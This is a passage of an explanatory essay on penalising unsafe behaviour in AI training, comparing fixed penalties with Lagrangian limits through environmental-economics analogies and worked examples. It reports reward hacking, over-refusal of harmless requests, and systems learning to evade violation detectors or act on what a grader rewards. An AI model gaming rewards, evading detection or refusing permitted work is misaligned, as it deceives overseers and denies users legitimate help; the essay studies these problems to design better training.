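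In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, OpenAI set the charge for a reported offence at zero. This removes the incentive to hide the offence, but it also means that confessing does nothing to deter it. Confessions are a way of finding unsafe behaviour, and their accuracy depends on how well another model can judge honesty. A developer who began subtracting points from the original answer for whatever the model confessed would again have to keep the charge no higher than the expected penalty for staying silent, because otherwise training would favour models that did not confess.

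## Choosing between a fixed penalty and a limit

The formula R − λv does not specify how a developer should choose λ. The developer can either fix λ before training and accept whatever amount of unsafe behaviour results, or set a limit on unsafe behaviour and accept whatever loss of task reward follows. A regulator has the same choice between taxing pollution and capping it.

### Prices and quantities under uncertainty

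If the regulator knew every cost and benefit, a fixed penalty and a limit would work equally well. In the smoke example, a tax of 6 per unit and an order to abate 6 units have the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice matters when the regulator is unsure what abatement costs.

The regulator has to announce a tax or a quantity before the true cost is known, and then live with it for some time. Under a tax, the firm abates less than the regulator expected if costs turn out high, and more if they turn out low. Under an order, the amount of abatement is certain but its cost is not. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the tax over the order is:

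Δ = σ²(B″ + C″)/(2C″²)

- Δ is how much better off society is, on average, under the best tax than under the best order.
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, which is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of it.
- C″ is how fast the marginal cost of abatement rises with each further unit.
- B″ is how fast the marginal benefit of abatement changes. It is zero if every unit of pollution does the same harm, and negative if each further unit of abatement prevents less harm than the one before.

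The tax is better when C″ is larger than the rate at which marginal benefit falls, so that B″ + C″ is positive. A larger σ² widens the gap between the two instruments but does not change which is better. The formula leaves out the regulator's uncertainty about benefits because it affects both instruments equally, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs.

In the smoke example, marginal cost rises by 1 per unit (C″ = 1) and every unit does damage of 6 (B″ = 0). Suppose marginal cost is either 2 higher or 2 lower than expected, with equal probability, so σ² = 4. The formula gives Δ = 4 × (0 + 1)/2 = 2 in favour of the tax. If costs are high, the firm abates 4 units under the tax and 6 under the order. The two extra units cost 14 to remove but would have done damage of 12, so the order loses 2. If costs are low, the firm abates 8 units under the tax and 6 under the order. Removing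 the other two would have cost 10 and prevented damage of 12, so the order again loses 2.

Now suppose harm rises steeply. The marginal benefit is still 6 at the target of 6 units, but it falls by 3 with each further unit of abatement (B″ = −3). The formula gives Δ = 4 × (−3 + 1)/2 = −4, so the order is better. If costs are high, the tax leaves two more units of smoke in the air than the order does. Those two units cause 18 of damage and would have cost 14 to remove. If costs are low, the tax leads the firm to remove two more units than the order requires, which costs 10 and brings a benefit of 6.

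Weitzman's example of steep harm is a river with just enough pollution to make it unfit for swimming. A little less would bring a large benefit, while a little more would hardly matter. In an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights, ordering airlines to provide them would be inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes. Weitzman also noticed that, under the formula, a tax can be disastrously worse than a limit if harm is steep or marginal cost is nearly flat, but is much better only in a narrow range of cases. A planner who mainly wants to avoid very bad mistakes will therefore often prefer limits. Weitzman (2019) found in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* that the rule also holds for several jurisdictions that pollute one another and face independent uncertainties.

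In training, the equivalent of a firm's uncertain cost of cutting pollution is the task reward that a system loses by acting safely, which developers seldom know in advance. This loss can be nearly the same for each safe action. In the coding example, the shortcut gains 0.2 of reward every time the system uses it. The shortcut therefore scores higher on every attempt at λ = 0.19 and on none at λ = 0.21, so a tiny error in λ changes the result completely. In real training, the shortcut gains different amounts on different tasks, so behaviour changes more gradually with λ.

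The choice also depends on how the harm grows as the behaviour increases. Each temporary file that a coding agent leaves behind wastes about the same amount of storage, which suggests a fixed penalty. An agent's requests to a shared server do almost no harm until there are enough of them to make the server fail for everyone, which suggests a limit.

These conclusions are inferences from economics, and one of Weitzman's assumptions fits training badly. Weitzman set aside the case where planners can continually adjust the price or quantity they set and producers respond at once, because there is then little reason to compare the two. A developer can change λ every few training steps, whereas a government changes a tax every few years. Developers can therefore reach a chosen quantity by adjusting a price, which is how they usually train under a limit.

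### Prices and prohibitions

Some harmful acts are unacceptable in any amount. In *Prices and Sanctions* (1984), the legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. The teaching website Living Economics explains that a sanction, unlike a price, makes a person's costs jump when they cross from permitted to forbidden behaviour.

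Suppose the law forbids the firm in the smoke example to emit more than 4 units, and inspectors catch every violation. Complying costs the firm 18, so any fine above 18 makes it comply, and a fine of 200 has the same effect as a fine of 20. The regulator therefore mainly has to choose the right limit. Under a tax, every change in the rate changes how much the firm emits, so the regulator has to choose the right rate. A tax has the advantage when the cost of complying differs greatly between firms, as it did in the smoke example.

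A developer can use the penalty in the reward R − λv as a price, by basing λ on an estimate of the harm, or as a sanction, by setting λ above anything the system could gain by acting unsafely. In both cases the learner receives only a score, and nothing in the score marks an act as forbidden. People notice the difference between a price and a sanction, and a well-known experiment suggests that it can change how they behave.

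### The day-care study

In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, a little under $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. These centres withdrew the fine twelve weeks later without explanation. The other four centres never had a fine.

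| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled over the first few weeks of the fine and stayed high after the centres withdrew it. Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation is that the fine changed what parents expected to happen if they were late. The contract had specified no penalty, so parents might have feared something serious, such as losing their place, if they came late too often. Once there was a fine, they could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. This was little compared with the 75-shekel fine for illegal parking, or the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter earned. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

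*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) found the same pattern in another ten centres. Lateness rose under the fine and rose again after it ended. This time the researchers also had data on each family, and the increase was largest among those who had often been late before. In a later online survey about an imagined day-care centre, however, people said that fines would make them less likely to be late, and their answers returned to the starting level once the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than real behaviour, but these suggest that the effect depends on circumstances that nobody has yet identified.

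The explanation does not carry over directly to training, because a penalty lowers an attempt's score whatever the system believes about the penalty, and the ordinary training update does not depend on how the system interprets a contract. A developer can still create a similar problem by replacing a strict rule with a mild penalty. Suppose any coding attempt that overwrites a user's files used to score 0, and the developer changes this to a deduction of 0.1. The shortcut's average score rises from 0 to 0.8, above the careful approach's 0.7, so the new penalty makes the unsafe behaviour worthwhile.

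### Training under a limit

To train under a limit, a developer asks for the highest average reward R that keeps the average of v at or below a chosen maximum d. The usual technique is the Lagrangian method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange. It keeps the penalised reward R − λv but changes λ as training proceeds. Mathematicians call this adjustable λ a Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper that argues for limits over fixed penalties, set out the simplest version. For a safety limit, it works as follows:

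1. State the limit d.
2. Run a batch of attempts and measure v̄, the average number of unsafe acts per attempt.
3. Change λ to λ + η(v̄ − d), or to 0 if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.
4. Update the policy using R − λv with the new λ, and return to step 2.

λ rises while the system exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. A fixed penalty is the special case η = 0, in which λ never moves.

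In the coding example, the careful approach scores 0.7 and the shortcut scores 0.9 − λ. Suppose the limit is one unsafe act in ten attempts (d = 0.1), the step size is 0.25, and λ starts at 0. The table shows three updates with invented measurements.

| Update | Measured v̄ | Excess over the limit | New λ | Shortcut's score at the new λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.675 |
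| 3 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.600 |

At λ = 0.1 the shortcut still scores higher than the careful approach, so the system uses it more. At λ = 0.225 the careful approach scores higher, and unsafe acts start to fall. λ rises once more because the system is still over the limit.

By then λ is well above the 0.2 it needed to reach. If the system stops using the shortcut altogether, λ falls by only 0.025 per update, so it takes five updates to drop below 0.2. The shortcut then scores higher again. If the system still tries it occasionally, its use will grow until λ rises above 0.2 again. Ramirez and colleagues count this kind of oscillation among the method's main weaknesses. A common remedy, PI control, makes λ respond to the size of the latest excess as well as to the running total. This steadies training but gives the developer more settings to tune.

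Compliance with a strict limit is also hard to measure. If a system commits an unsafe act in one attempt per thousand on average, about 61% of batches of 500 attempts will contain no unsafe acts, so changes in λ will mostly reflect chance.

Detector errors can also make a limit impossible to meet. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of safe attempts, the measured rate can't fall below 2%, however carefully the system works. With a limit of 1%, λ would keep rising until the system did better by doing nothing. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful sign that the limit may be unachievable.

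Missed violations have the opposite effect. If the detector catches one unsafe act in twenty, a measured rate of 0.1 per attempt means a true rate of 2. If the system then learns to avoid detection, the measured rate falls and the method lowers the penalty λ, although behaviour has not improved. A fixed penalty would not fall. The worry that training favours undetected violations is therefore stronger for a limit, unless the developer checks the detector separately.

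A limit on an average can also hide serious cases when v is a score that can be negative. If three very harmless attempts score −1 each and one harmful attempt scores 3, the average is 0, which satisfies a limit of 0. A count of unsafe acts avoids this offsetting because it can't be negative.

### Comparing limits with fixed penalties

The strongest practical argument for a limit is that it needs less tuning. A developer who fixes λ usually has a target level of unsafe behaviour in mind, but λ only sets a rate of exchange between safety and reward. The developer has to train with a given λ to find out how much unsafe behaviour it allows. Ramirez and colleagues show the problem with a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters set to zero. They started with one penalty that was too weak and one that was too strong, then repeatedly tried a value in between. It took seven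 full training runs to come within one percentage point of the target, which the Lagrangian method can reach in one. For a system that takes two weeks to train, seven consecutive runs would take more than three months.

Ramirez and colleagues also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, both as fixed penalties and as step sizes for the Lagrangian method. None of the fixed penalties landed on the target, while 15 of the step sizes did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest. A finer search might have found a suitable penalty, as they acknowledge, but the step size was much easier to choose. The method added 5% to the running time in this experiment and under 2% in a sparsity experiment. Neither task concerns safety, and the timed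 runs lasted only seconds or minutes. The experiments therefore show why tuning λ is laborious, but not how well limits work for large language models. (Ramirez and colleagues also prove that a limit can have solutions that no fixed penalty reaches.)

They also argue that a limit makes developers more accountable. Other people can check whether a developer meets a stated limit and can see when the developer relaxes it. Lowering the fixed penalty, λ, relaxes the requirement just as much, but the change can pass for routine tuning.

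Safe RLHF (2023) brought the Lagrangian method to language models, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains one model to score how helpful a response is and another to score how harmful it is, and adjusts the penalty weight λ to keep average harm under a limit.

More recently, in *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried both a fixed penalty and a limit on the same problem. They started with language models that had learned to exploit their reward models. From each model's responses, they worked out what reward it appeared to pursue and split this reward into features. Using known examples of reward hacking, they identified the features responsible, such as padding and stock refusal phrases. They then retrained the models in several ways. One subtracted a fixed multiple of the hacking features' contribution from the reward. Another limited that contribution,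 typically to 10–20% of its original level, and adjusted λ to meet the limit.

| | Original training | Fixed penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of the reward-model score over true quality | 1.86 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Comparisons won at equal length | 50.0% | 67.2% | 68.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 23.4% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests refused | 89.8% | 91.2% | 90.9% |

The two versions did almost equally well. Both did better than a third version, which only stopped rewarding the hacking features and still refused 10.8% of harmless requests. A well-chosen fixed penalty can therefore match a limit, but a limit is easier to set. Beigi and colleagues also say that the limit guarantees low levels of hacking once training converges, but Ramirez and colleagues note that such methods have no general guarantee of converging for neural networks. A system that meets its limit in training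 may also exceed it on new tasks, though systems trained with fixed penalties have the same problem.

### How large a fixed penalty must be

To use a fixed penalty as a prohibition, a developer needs to set λ higher than anything the system could gain by acting unsafely. With a perfect detector and a reward between 0 and 1 for a whole attempt, any λ above 1 is enough. The calculation is harder when rewards arrive step by step, because the system can keep earning them for some time before the harm occurs.

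*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) solved this problem for systems whose actions have predictable results. An engineer lists the unsafe states, such as a robot having fallen over, and entering one counts as a violation. The system may pass a point of no return before then. A speeding car, for instance, may already be unable to stop before it hits someone. Let H be the largest number of steps from such a point to the violation. After a violation, the system receives a reward of −λ at every later step. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

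The bound compares extreme cases. The luckiest unsafe system earns the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps and then the penalty for ever. The unluckiest safe system earns the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. Safe actions always score higher if

λ > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ must exceed 0.11 if H is 10 and 1.73 if H is 100. Because the penalty recurs at every step, these values are equivalent to single penalties of about 11 and 173 at the moment of violation. As with the fine of more than 18 in the smoke example, the size of the penalty needed depends only on the possible gain, not on the severity of the harm.

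The bound fails if the engineer's list is incomplete, or if there is no limit on how long after the point of no return a violation can occur. Setting λ higher than necessary can also slow learning. In simulations of walking and running robots, Thomas and colleagues found that larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations, but the robots learned their tasks more slowly.

Chance makes the required penalty larger. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, considered tasks that end when the system reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They define a safe policy as one that makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. For rewards between R_min and R_max at each step, the penalty for an unsafe ending has to exceed

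(R_max − R_min) × D/K

and it must also be worse than any ordinary reward. D is the longest time, on average, that any policy takes to finish the task from any starting point. K measures how much the system's choices affect its chance of ending safely, from 0 for no effect to 1 in a fully predictable world. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and D is 10 steps, the penalty has to exceed 10 when K = 1 and 50 when K = 0.2. A long task gives the system more reason to end it early in an unsafe state, and weak control means that a large effort to be safe brings only a small reduction in risk.

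D and K are hard to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training from the gap between the highest and lowest future reward that the learner predicts. They tested this in a small grid world with a pool of lava. The learner went into the lava when the penalty was too small, and training took longer when it was too large. The estimated penalty balanced safety and training time well.

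In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate, while two methods with a limit of zero collisions, one of them Lagrangian, still failed often. The robot trained with the penalty earned less reward because it took longer, safer routes. This result is the best evidence against treating limits as the better choice for every serious harm. However, a collision in this task is easy to detect and ends the attempt, so a large penalty had none of the problems that false alarms and missed violations cause.

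These bounds suit harms that a developer wants to rule out entirely. Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, even though breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest using a fraction of the full penalty for lesser harms.

### How group training can cancel λ

Even a carefully chosen λ can have no effect if the training procedure rescales rewards. Many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group procedure described earlier. Its original form calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

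Suppose four attempts all finish the task with R = 1, and one of them contains an unsafe act. With λ = 0.1, the penalised rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.975 and their standard deviation is 0.043, so the advantages are 0.58 for each safe attempt and −1.73 for the unsafe one. With λ = 10, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and −9. The average is −1.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so the advantages are again 0.58 and −1.73. Whenever attempts differ only in the penalty, λ multiplies both the differences from the average and the standard deviation, so it cancels out of the advantages.

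λ does matter when task rewards differ as well, but its effect has a ceiling. The next table is for a group with one attempt of each kind.

| λ | Safe success | Safe failure | Unsafe success | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | −0.90 | 0.90 | −1.09 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.41 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |

With λ = 0.1, training reinforces unsafe success almost as strongly as safe success. With λ = 10, it discourages unsafe attempts whether they succeed or fail, but it reinforces safe failure almost as strongly as safe success. The gap between safe success and safe failure shrinks from 1.99 to 0.20, so the system learns little about how to do the task. Raising λ to 100 would hardly discourage unsafe attempts any further, and would shrink that gap by another factor of ten.

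This also affects limits when a system finishes nearly every task, because the attempts within most groups then differ only in their penalties. The Lagrangian method may keep raising λ because the system exceeds the limit, even though a higher λ changes nothing in those groups. A developer who saw λ climb without effect might wrongly conclude that the limit was impossible to meet.

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dynalize does. The unsafe attempt in the first group then gets −0.075 at λ = 0.1 and −7.5 at λ = 10, so λ has its full effect. But training may become less steady, because groups with large penalties produce much larger updates than others.

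Another remedy, used by Li and Shi, is to rescale the task reward and the violations separately before combining them. In the group of four successes, the task part is zero for every attempt and the unsafe attempt's violation score is 1.73, so its advantage is −0.17 at λ = 0.1 and −17.3 at λ = 10. λ now has an effect again, but it weighs one standard deviation of violations against one standard deviation of task reward, so the break-even value of 0.2 from the coding example no longer applies. The method also loses some information about the number of unsafe acts. If only one attempt in a group is unsafe, it gets the same violation score for one unsafe act as for ten.

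### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues criticise the use of penalties to enforce non-negotiable requirements. They consider penalties more natural for preferences, quantities that a developer only wants to discourage, and proxies with no clear threshold. In these cases, a limit would impose a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour that isn't present in the problem itself.

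Weitzman's analysis supports this view. When each further unit of unsafe behaviour does about the same harm, a fixed λ leads the system to cut that behaviour a lot where doing so sacrifices little reward, and only a little where it sacrifices much. A limit can be too strict or too loose. If the task proves harder than expected, the limit forces large sacrifices of reward to prevent minor harm. If the task proves easier, λ falls to zero once the system is below the limit, so no penalty pushes it to improve further. For example, a system with a limit of 0.1 would not be pushed towards 0.02, even if it could get there with almost no loss of reward.

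The stylistic habits that Dynalize penalises are a good example of faults that suit a fixed penalty. Each use of an overused word makes a story slightly worse, and there is no particular number of uses beyond which a reader can't tolerate it. A developer could reasonably give such faults a fixed penalty and set a limit on destructive commands in the same training run.

A limit can also help with choosing a fixed penalty. If λ settles while the system just meets its limit, its value is roughly the task reward the system gives up to avoid one more unsafe act. Economists call this a shadow price. A developer who set a limit of 0.1 and found that λ settled at 0.2 could ask whether preventing one more unsafe act is worth 0.2 of a finished task. The limit is too loose if it is worth more than that and too strict if it is worth less.

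## Checking whether any fixed penalty can produce the wanted behaviour

A developer who has tried several values of λ without getting the wanted behaviour may only need a finer search. But in some problems no fixed value works, so further searching wastes training runs. Whether this can happen depends on a property called convexity.

### Convexity

In the smoke example, each further unit of abatement costs the firm more than the one before, so its total cost curve is convex, meaning that it gets steadily steeper. The marginal cost rises from 0 to 10 as the firm abates its 10 units, so each tax in that range leads to exactly one level of abatement, and the regulator can reach any level by choosing the matching tax.

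Convexity can fail because the harm levels off as pollution grows, or because the firm has a second technology that makes further abatement cheaper.

### When Pigou's rule holds at a poor outcome

Suppose the firm's only neighbour is a laundry that loses 6 for each unit of smoke and closes when the smoke reaches 8 units, having lost 48. With no tax, the firm emits 10 units. The laundry has already closed at that level, so one more unit does no harm and the tax of zero equals the marginal damage. The total cost to society is 48. A tax of 6 reduces the smoke to 4 units. The laundry can operate at that level and each unit does damage of 6, so this tax also equals the marginal damage, but the total cost is 42.

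Pigou's rule holds at both outcomes, so it doesn't show that the second is better. If the laundry were smaller and closed at 5 units, after losing 30, the rule would again hold at both outcomes, but leaving the smoke alone would be cheaper (30 against 42).

William Baumol and David Bradford, and separately David Starrett, published the classic papers on this problem in 1972. *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set*, a textbook chapter by Baumol and Oates (1988), explains that any strong enough harm breaks convexity. Society may then face several separate outcomes, each better than any similar outcome, and must compare them directly. Taxes can move an economy between possible outcomes but cannot change which outcomes are possible, and they may lead away from the best one. *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, a later paper that builds on Starrett's, links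 the problem to harmful by-products such as pollution.

The regulator also has to measure marginal damage at the optimum rather than at today's level of activity. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, gave the example of a factory where one more unit of output now does 50 cents of damage but would do only 20 cents after the best clean-up, so the right tax is 20 cents. For the large laundry, a tax based on today's damage would be too low, because that damage is zero and the right tax is 6.

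A developer could make the same mistake. If a coding system overwrites files so often that nobody keeps anything valuable where it works, one more overwritten file does almost no harm. An estimate of λ based on present harm would be close to zero. The developer should instead estimate how much harm an overwritten file would do if people trusted the system with their work.

### Outcomes that no tax can reach

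Suppose again that each unit of smoke does damage, but that the firm can now buy a scrubber, which cleans smoke, for a fixed cost of 8. The scrubber halves the marginal cost of abatement, so abating *a* units costs 8 + *a*²/4 instead of *a*²/2.

| Tax per unit | Cheaper choice for the firm | Units abated | Units emitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No scrubber | 3 | 7 |
| 3.9 | No scrubber | 3.9 | 6.1 |
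| 4.1 | Scrubber | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | Scrubber | 10 | 0 |

At a tax of exactly 4, the firm pays 32 in total whether it emits 6 units without a scrubber or 2 units with one. No tax leads to emissions between 2 and 6. If the regulator wants emissions of 4 units, the cheapest way is to abate 6 units with a scrubber, at a cost of 17. A tax of 3 would make a firm that already had a scrubber do this, but it gives a firm without one no reason to buy it.

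Amacher and Malik found this gap in a model of a firm with a discrete choice of technologies (*Pollution Taxes When Firms Choose Technologies*, 2002). When the regulator commits to a tax first, no tax can produce pollution levels within a certain range, and the best level may lie in that range. The regulator may do better if the firm chooses its technology first. In the example, a regulator who wants 4 units would then charge 3 if the firm had a scrubber and 6 if it did not. The firm's total bill would be 29 with the scrubber and 42 without, so it would buy one.

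A developer can copy this order by waiting until the system has settled on a safe strategy and then lowering λ. But the lower λ may bring the unsafe strategy back, because the learner gives up task reward every time it uses the safe one, whereas the firm has already paid for its scrubber.

Requate (1995), in *Incentives to Adopt New Technologies Under Different Pollution-Control Policies*, modelled an industry that firms can enter freely, choosing between a conventional technology and a cleaner one with higher fixed costs. Every firm uses the conventional technology below a critical tax and the clean one above it. A small increase past the critical tax therefore makes pollution drop suddenly while output changes smoothly, which Requate calls an "industrial revolution". At the critical tax, any mix of the two technologies is possible.

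Sometimes the cheapest way to meet an emissions limit is for only some firms to buy scrubbers. Suppose ten firms like the one in the example may emit 40 units in total. If five buy scrubbers and emit 2 units each while the other five emit 6 each, abatement costs 160 in total. Meeting the same limit would cost 170 if all ten bought scrubbers and 180 if none did. A tax of 4 could produce the cheapest split, but it could also result in all ten firms buying scrubbers or none doing so, so total emissions could be anywhere from 20 to 60. If the government instead issues 40 permits that firms can trade, the permit price also settles at 4, but the limited number of permits ensures that exactly five firms buy scrubbers.

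In Requate's model, if the regulator sets the number of permits before the clean technology exists, too few or too many firms can end up adopting it. But adoption never makes society worse off under permits, while it can under an outdated tax, because firms then spend more on clean air than it is worth.

The sudden jump also depends on the firms being alike. Firms that differ switch at different tax rates, so one large jump becomes many small steps. In *On the Incentives Created by Policy Instruments to Adopt Advanced Abatement Technology*, Requate and Unold (2001) found that a regulator who knows the new technology can bring about the right amount of adoption among many differing firms. Requate's (2005) survey of the field concluded that taxes and permits are almost equivalent under competition if the government anticipates the new technology or responds to it optimally.

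### Two examples from learning

A small example from Ramirez and colleagues has the same gap. A system chooses a number x between 0 and π/2. Training minimises its loss, cos x, and sin x can represent its unsafe behaviour. A larger x lowers the loss but makes the system less safe. If the limit on unsafe behaviour is 0.5, the best choice is x = π/6, with a loss of 0.87.

With a fixed penalty rate c, training minimises

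cos x + c·sin x

The second derivative of this expression is −(cos x + c·sin x), which is negative everywhere between the two ends. The graph is therefore an arch, and its lowest point is always at one end. The value is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, so the two ends are equal when c = 1. If c is below 1, the system goes to π/2, which violates the limit. If c is above 1, it goes to 0, which is safer than the limit requires and raises the loss to 1.

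No value of c leads to π/6. At c = 0.58, π/6 is the top of the arch, with a value of 1.15, and both ends score better because they are lower. π/6 still passes the usual test for a best choice, because the slope there is zero.

This system must choose a single x. If it could pick 0 or π/2 at random on each attempt, with equal probability, its unsafe behaviour would also average 0.5 and its average loss would fall to 0.5. Randomising would achieve the intermediate level here, just as a mix of technologies did for the ten firms. But a fixed penalty still cannot produce the right mix, as Szepesvári (2020) shows with a two-state problem in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*.

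A system starts on the left 80% of the time and on the right 20% of the time, and only its first action counts. On the left it can stay, which gives a reward and a safety score of 0, or move right, which gives a reward of 1 but a safety score of −1. On the right it can only stay, which gives a reward and a safety score of 1. The average safety score must not fall below 0. The system can therefore move right in at most a quarter of the cases where it starts on the left, so the best policy stays left with probability 0.75.

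A fixed penalty adds λ times the safety score to the reward, so moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying left is worth 0.

| | Policy | Average reward | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ below 1 | Always move right | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| λ above 1 | Always stay left | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| λ exactly 1 | Any | 0.2 to 1.0 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Best policy under the limit | Stay left with probability 0.75 | 0.4 | 0 |

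At λ = 1 every policy gets the same penalised score of 0.4, so training on that score won't favour the best one. Under a limit, the best policy may have to choose some actions at random. But at least one of the policies that maximise a single reward doesn't randomise, so a policy that has to randomise can maximise the penalised score only by tying with others.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy does equally well against an opponent who plays at random, but only random play gives the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, in the two-state problem, λ remains at 1 only if the system stays left with probability 0.75, because the Lagrangian update raises λ while the system breaks the limit and lowers it otherwise.

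### Showing the policy the current penalty

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a simple patrol task. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the task exactly.

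No fixed weights on the two regions produce the wanted behaviour. If both weights are below 1, visiting the base earns the most reward, so the robot spends half its time there, and nothing makes it divide the other half fairly. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same.

The remedy is to make the penalty rates part of what the policy observes, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call state augmentation:

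1. In training, draw the rates at random and give them to the policy as an extra input.
2. Train the policy to maximise the penalised reward for whatever rates it receives.
3. After training, start the rates at 0 and keep updating them while the robot works. A region's rate rises while the robot spends too little time there and falls otherwise.

Each rate then tracks how far the robot has fallen behind in one region, and the robot goes there once the rate is high enough. At any moment it follows one of the extreme policies, but over time it switches between them in the right proportions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the robot meets every requirement in the long run and that its reward comes close to the best possible, and closer still when the rates change in smaller steps. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements by some margin. In a larger test with four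 regions, all 100 runs met the requirements.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) develops a related method in which the policy receives a running total of how far it is above or below its limit. An earlier version set the reward to minus infinity once a system had used up its allowance. The new version keeps the penalty bounded, so its designers can calculate how much reward the system may lose and how far it may exceed the limit while it learns.

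State augmentation has serious drawbacks for the safety of a deployed system. The developer must keep measuring unsafe behaviour after training, with a detector that works in real use. The policy also learns to act unsafely whenever its input shows a low penalty. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's good behaviour depended on what it believed its grader would reward, and state augmentation deliberately trains that kind of dependence. The method works much better for quotas, such as a limit on requests to a shared server, than for acts that a system should never commit.

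### Why λ oscillates and how to steady it

Ties also explain much of the oscillation in ordinary training under a limit. In the coding example, nothing moves the system towards the wanted mix at the tie of λ = 0.2, so λ keeps rising above 0.2 and falling back below it.

The swings grow larger when the policy is slow to respond to a change in the rate. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained the patrol robot with ordinary Lagrangian updates, one rate passed the critical value after about 382,000 practice runs, but the policy did not switch until about 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do. The rate kept rising during that delay, so the robot strayed further from its requirements than it did with state augmentation. The requirements held on average over training, but no single version of the policy met them. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary moment may therefore release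 a policy at one extreme of the swings.

PI control, the remedy mentioned earlier, damps these swings by removing the tie. Ramirez and colleagues explain that it is equivalent to adding a penalty on the square of the excess. In the cosine example, training then minimises

cos x + λ·sin x + (ρ/2)(sin x − 0.5)²

where ρ is the strength of the damping. At π/6 the first two terms curve downwards by 1.15 and the new term curves upwards by 0.75ρ. Once ρ is greater than about 1.54, the top of the arch becomes the bottom of a dip, and the system can settle there. In tests with eight different limits, plain updates either oscillated or stuck at an end, while damped updates reached the right value of x every time.

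In tax terms, a damped penalty charges a higher rate when emissions are above the target and a lower rate when they are below it. This avoids relying on a single rate to hold the firm at a point where it is indifferent between emitting more and emitting less.

How fast λ changes relative to the policy also matters. Szepesvári points out that most methods of this kind change λ slowly and the policy quickly, which in a simple simulation left the policy swinging between its extremes. Reversing the speeds let the policy settle at the right mix, though the oscillations on the way were large enough to worry Szepesvári.

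Another option is to average over the versions of a model saved during training. If a tenth of a coding system's saved versions always use the shortcut and the rest never do, choosing a version at random for each attempt will result in the shortcut being used 10% of the time. But this requires keeping many copies of the model, and averaging their parameters into one model need not give the average behaviour.

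### How much this matters for large models

The problem only arises when the wanted behaviour lies between extremes. If a system should never delete a database without permission, a large enough λ makes never doing so the highest-scoring choice. Many behaviours that look like compromises are also different rules for different situations. An assistant that should delete some files and keep others does not need to delete at random, because the developer can penalise only unauthorised deletions. Szepesvári adds that random behaviour is hard to defend in many applications because it makes decisions harder to explain and reproduce. But checking whether any non-random policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

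If the developer wants a compromise, large language models have some advantages over the toy examples. They choose their outputs partly at random, so they can mix strategies. They also work on many tasks, and the shortcut gains more on some than on others. A model therefore switches to the careful approach at different values of λ for different tasks, much as different firms cut pollution at different tax rates, and the overall rate of unsafe behaviour falls in small steps as λ rises.

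Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from the version they started with, usually in proportion to a measure of difference called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If β is the strength of this second penalty, the best policy uses the shortcut and the careful approach in their original ratio multiplied by

exp((0.2 − λ)/β)

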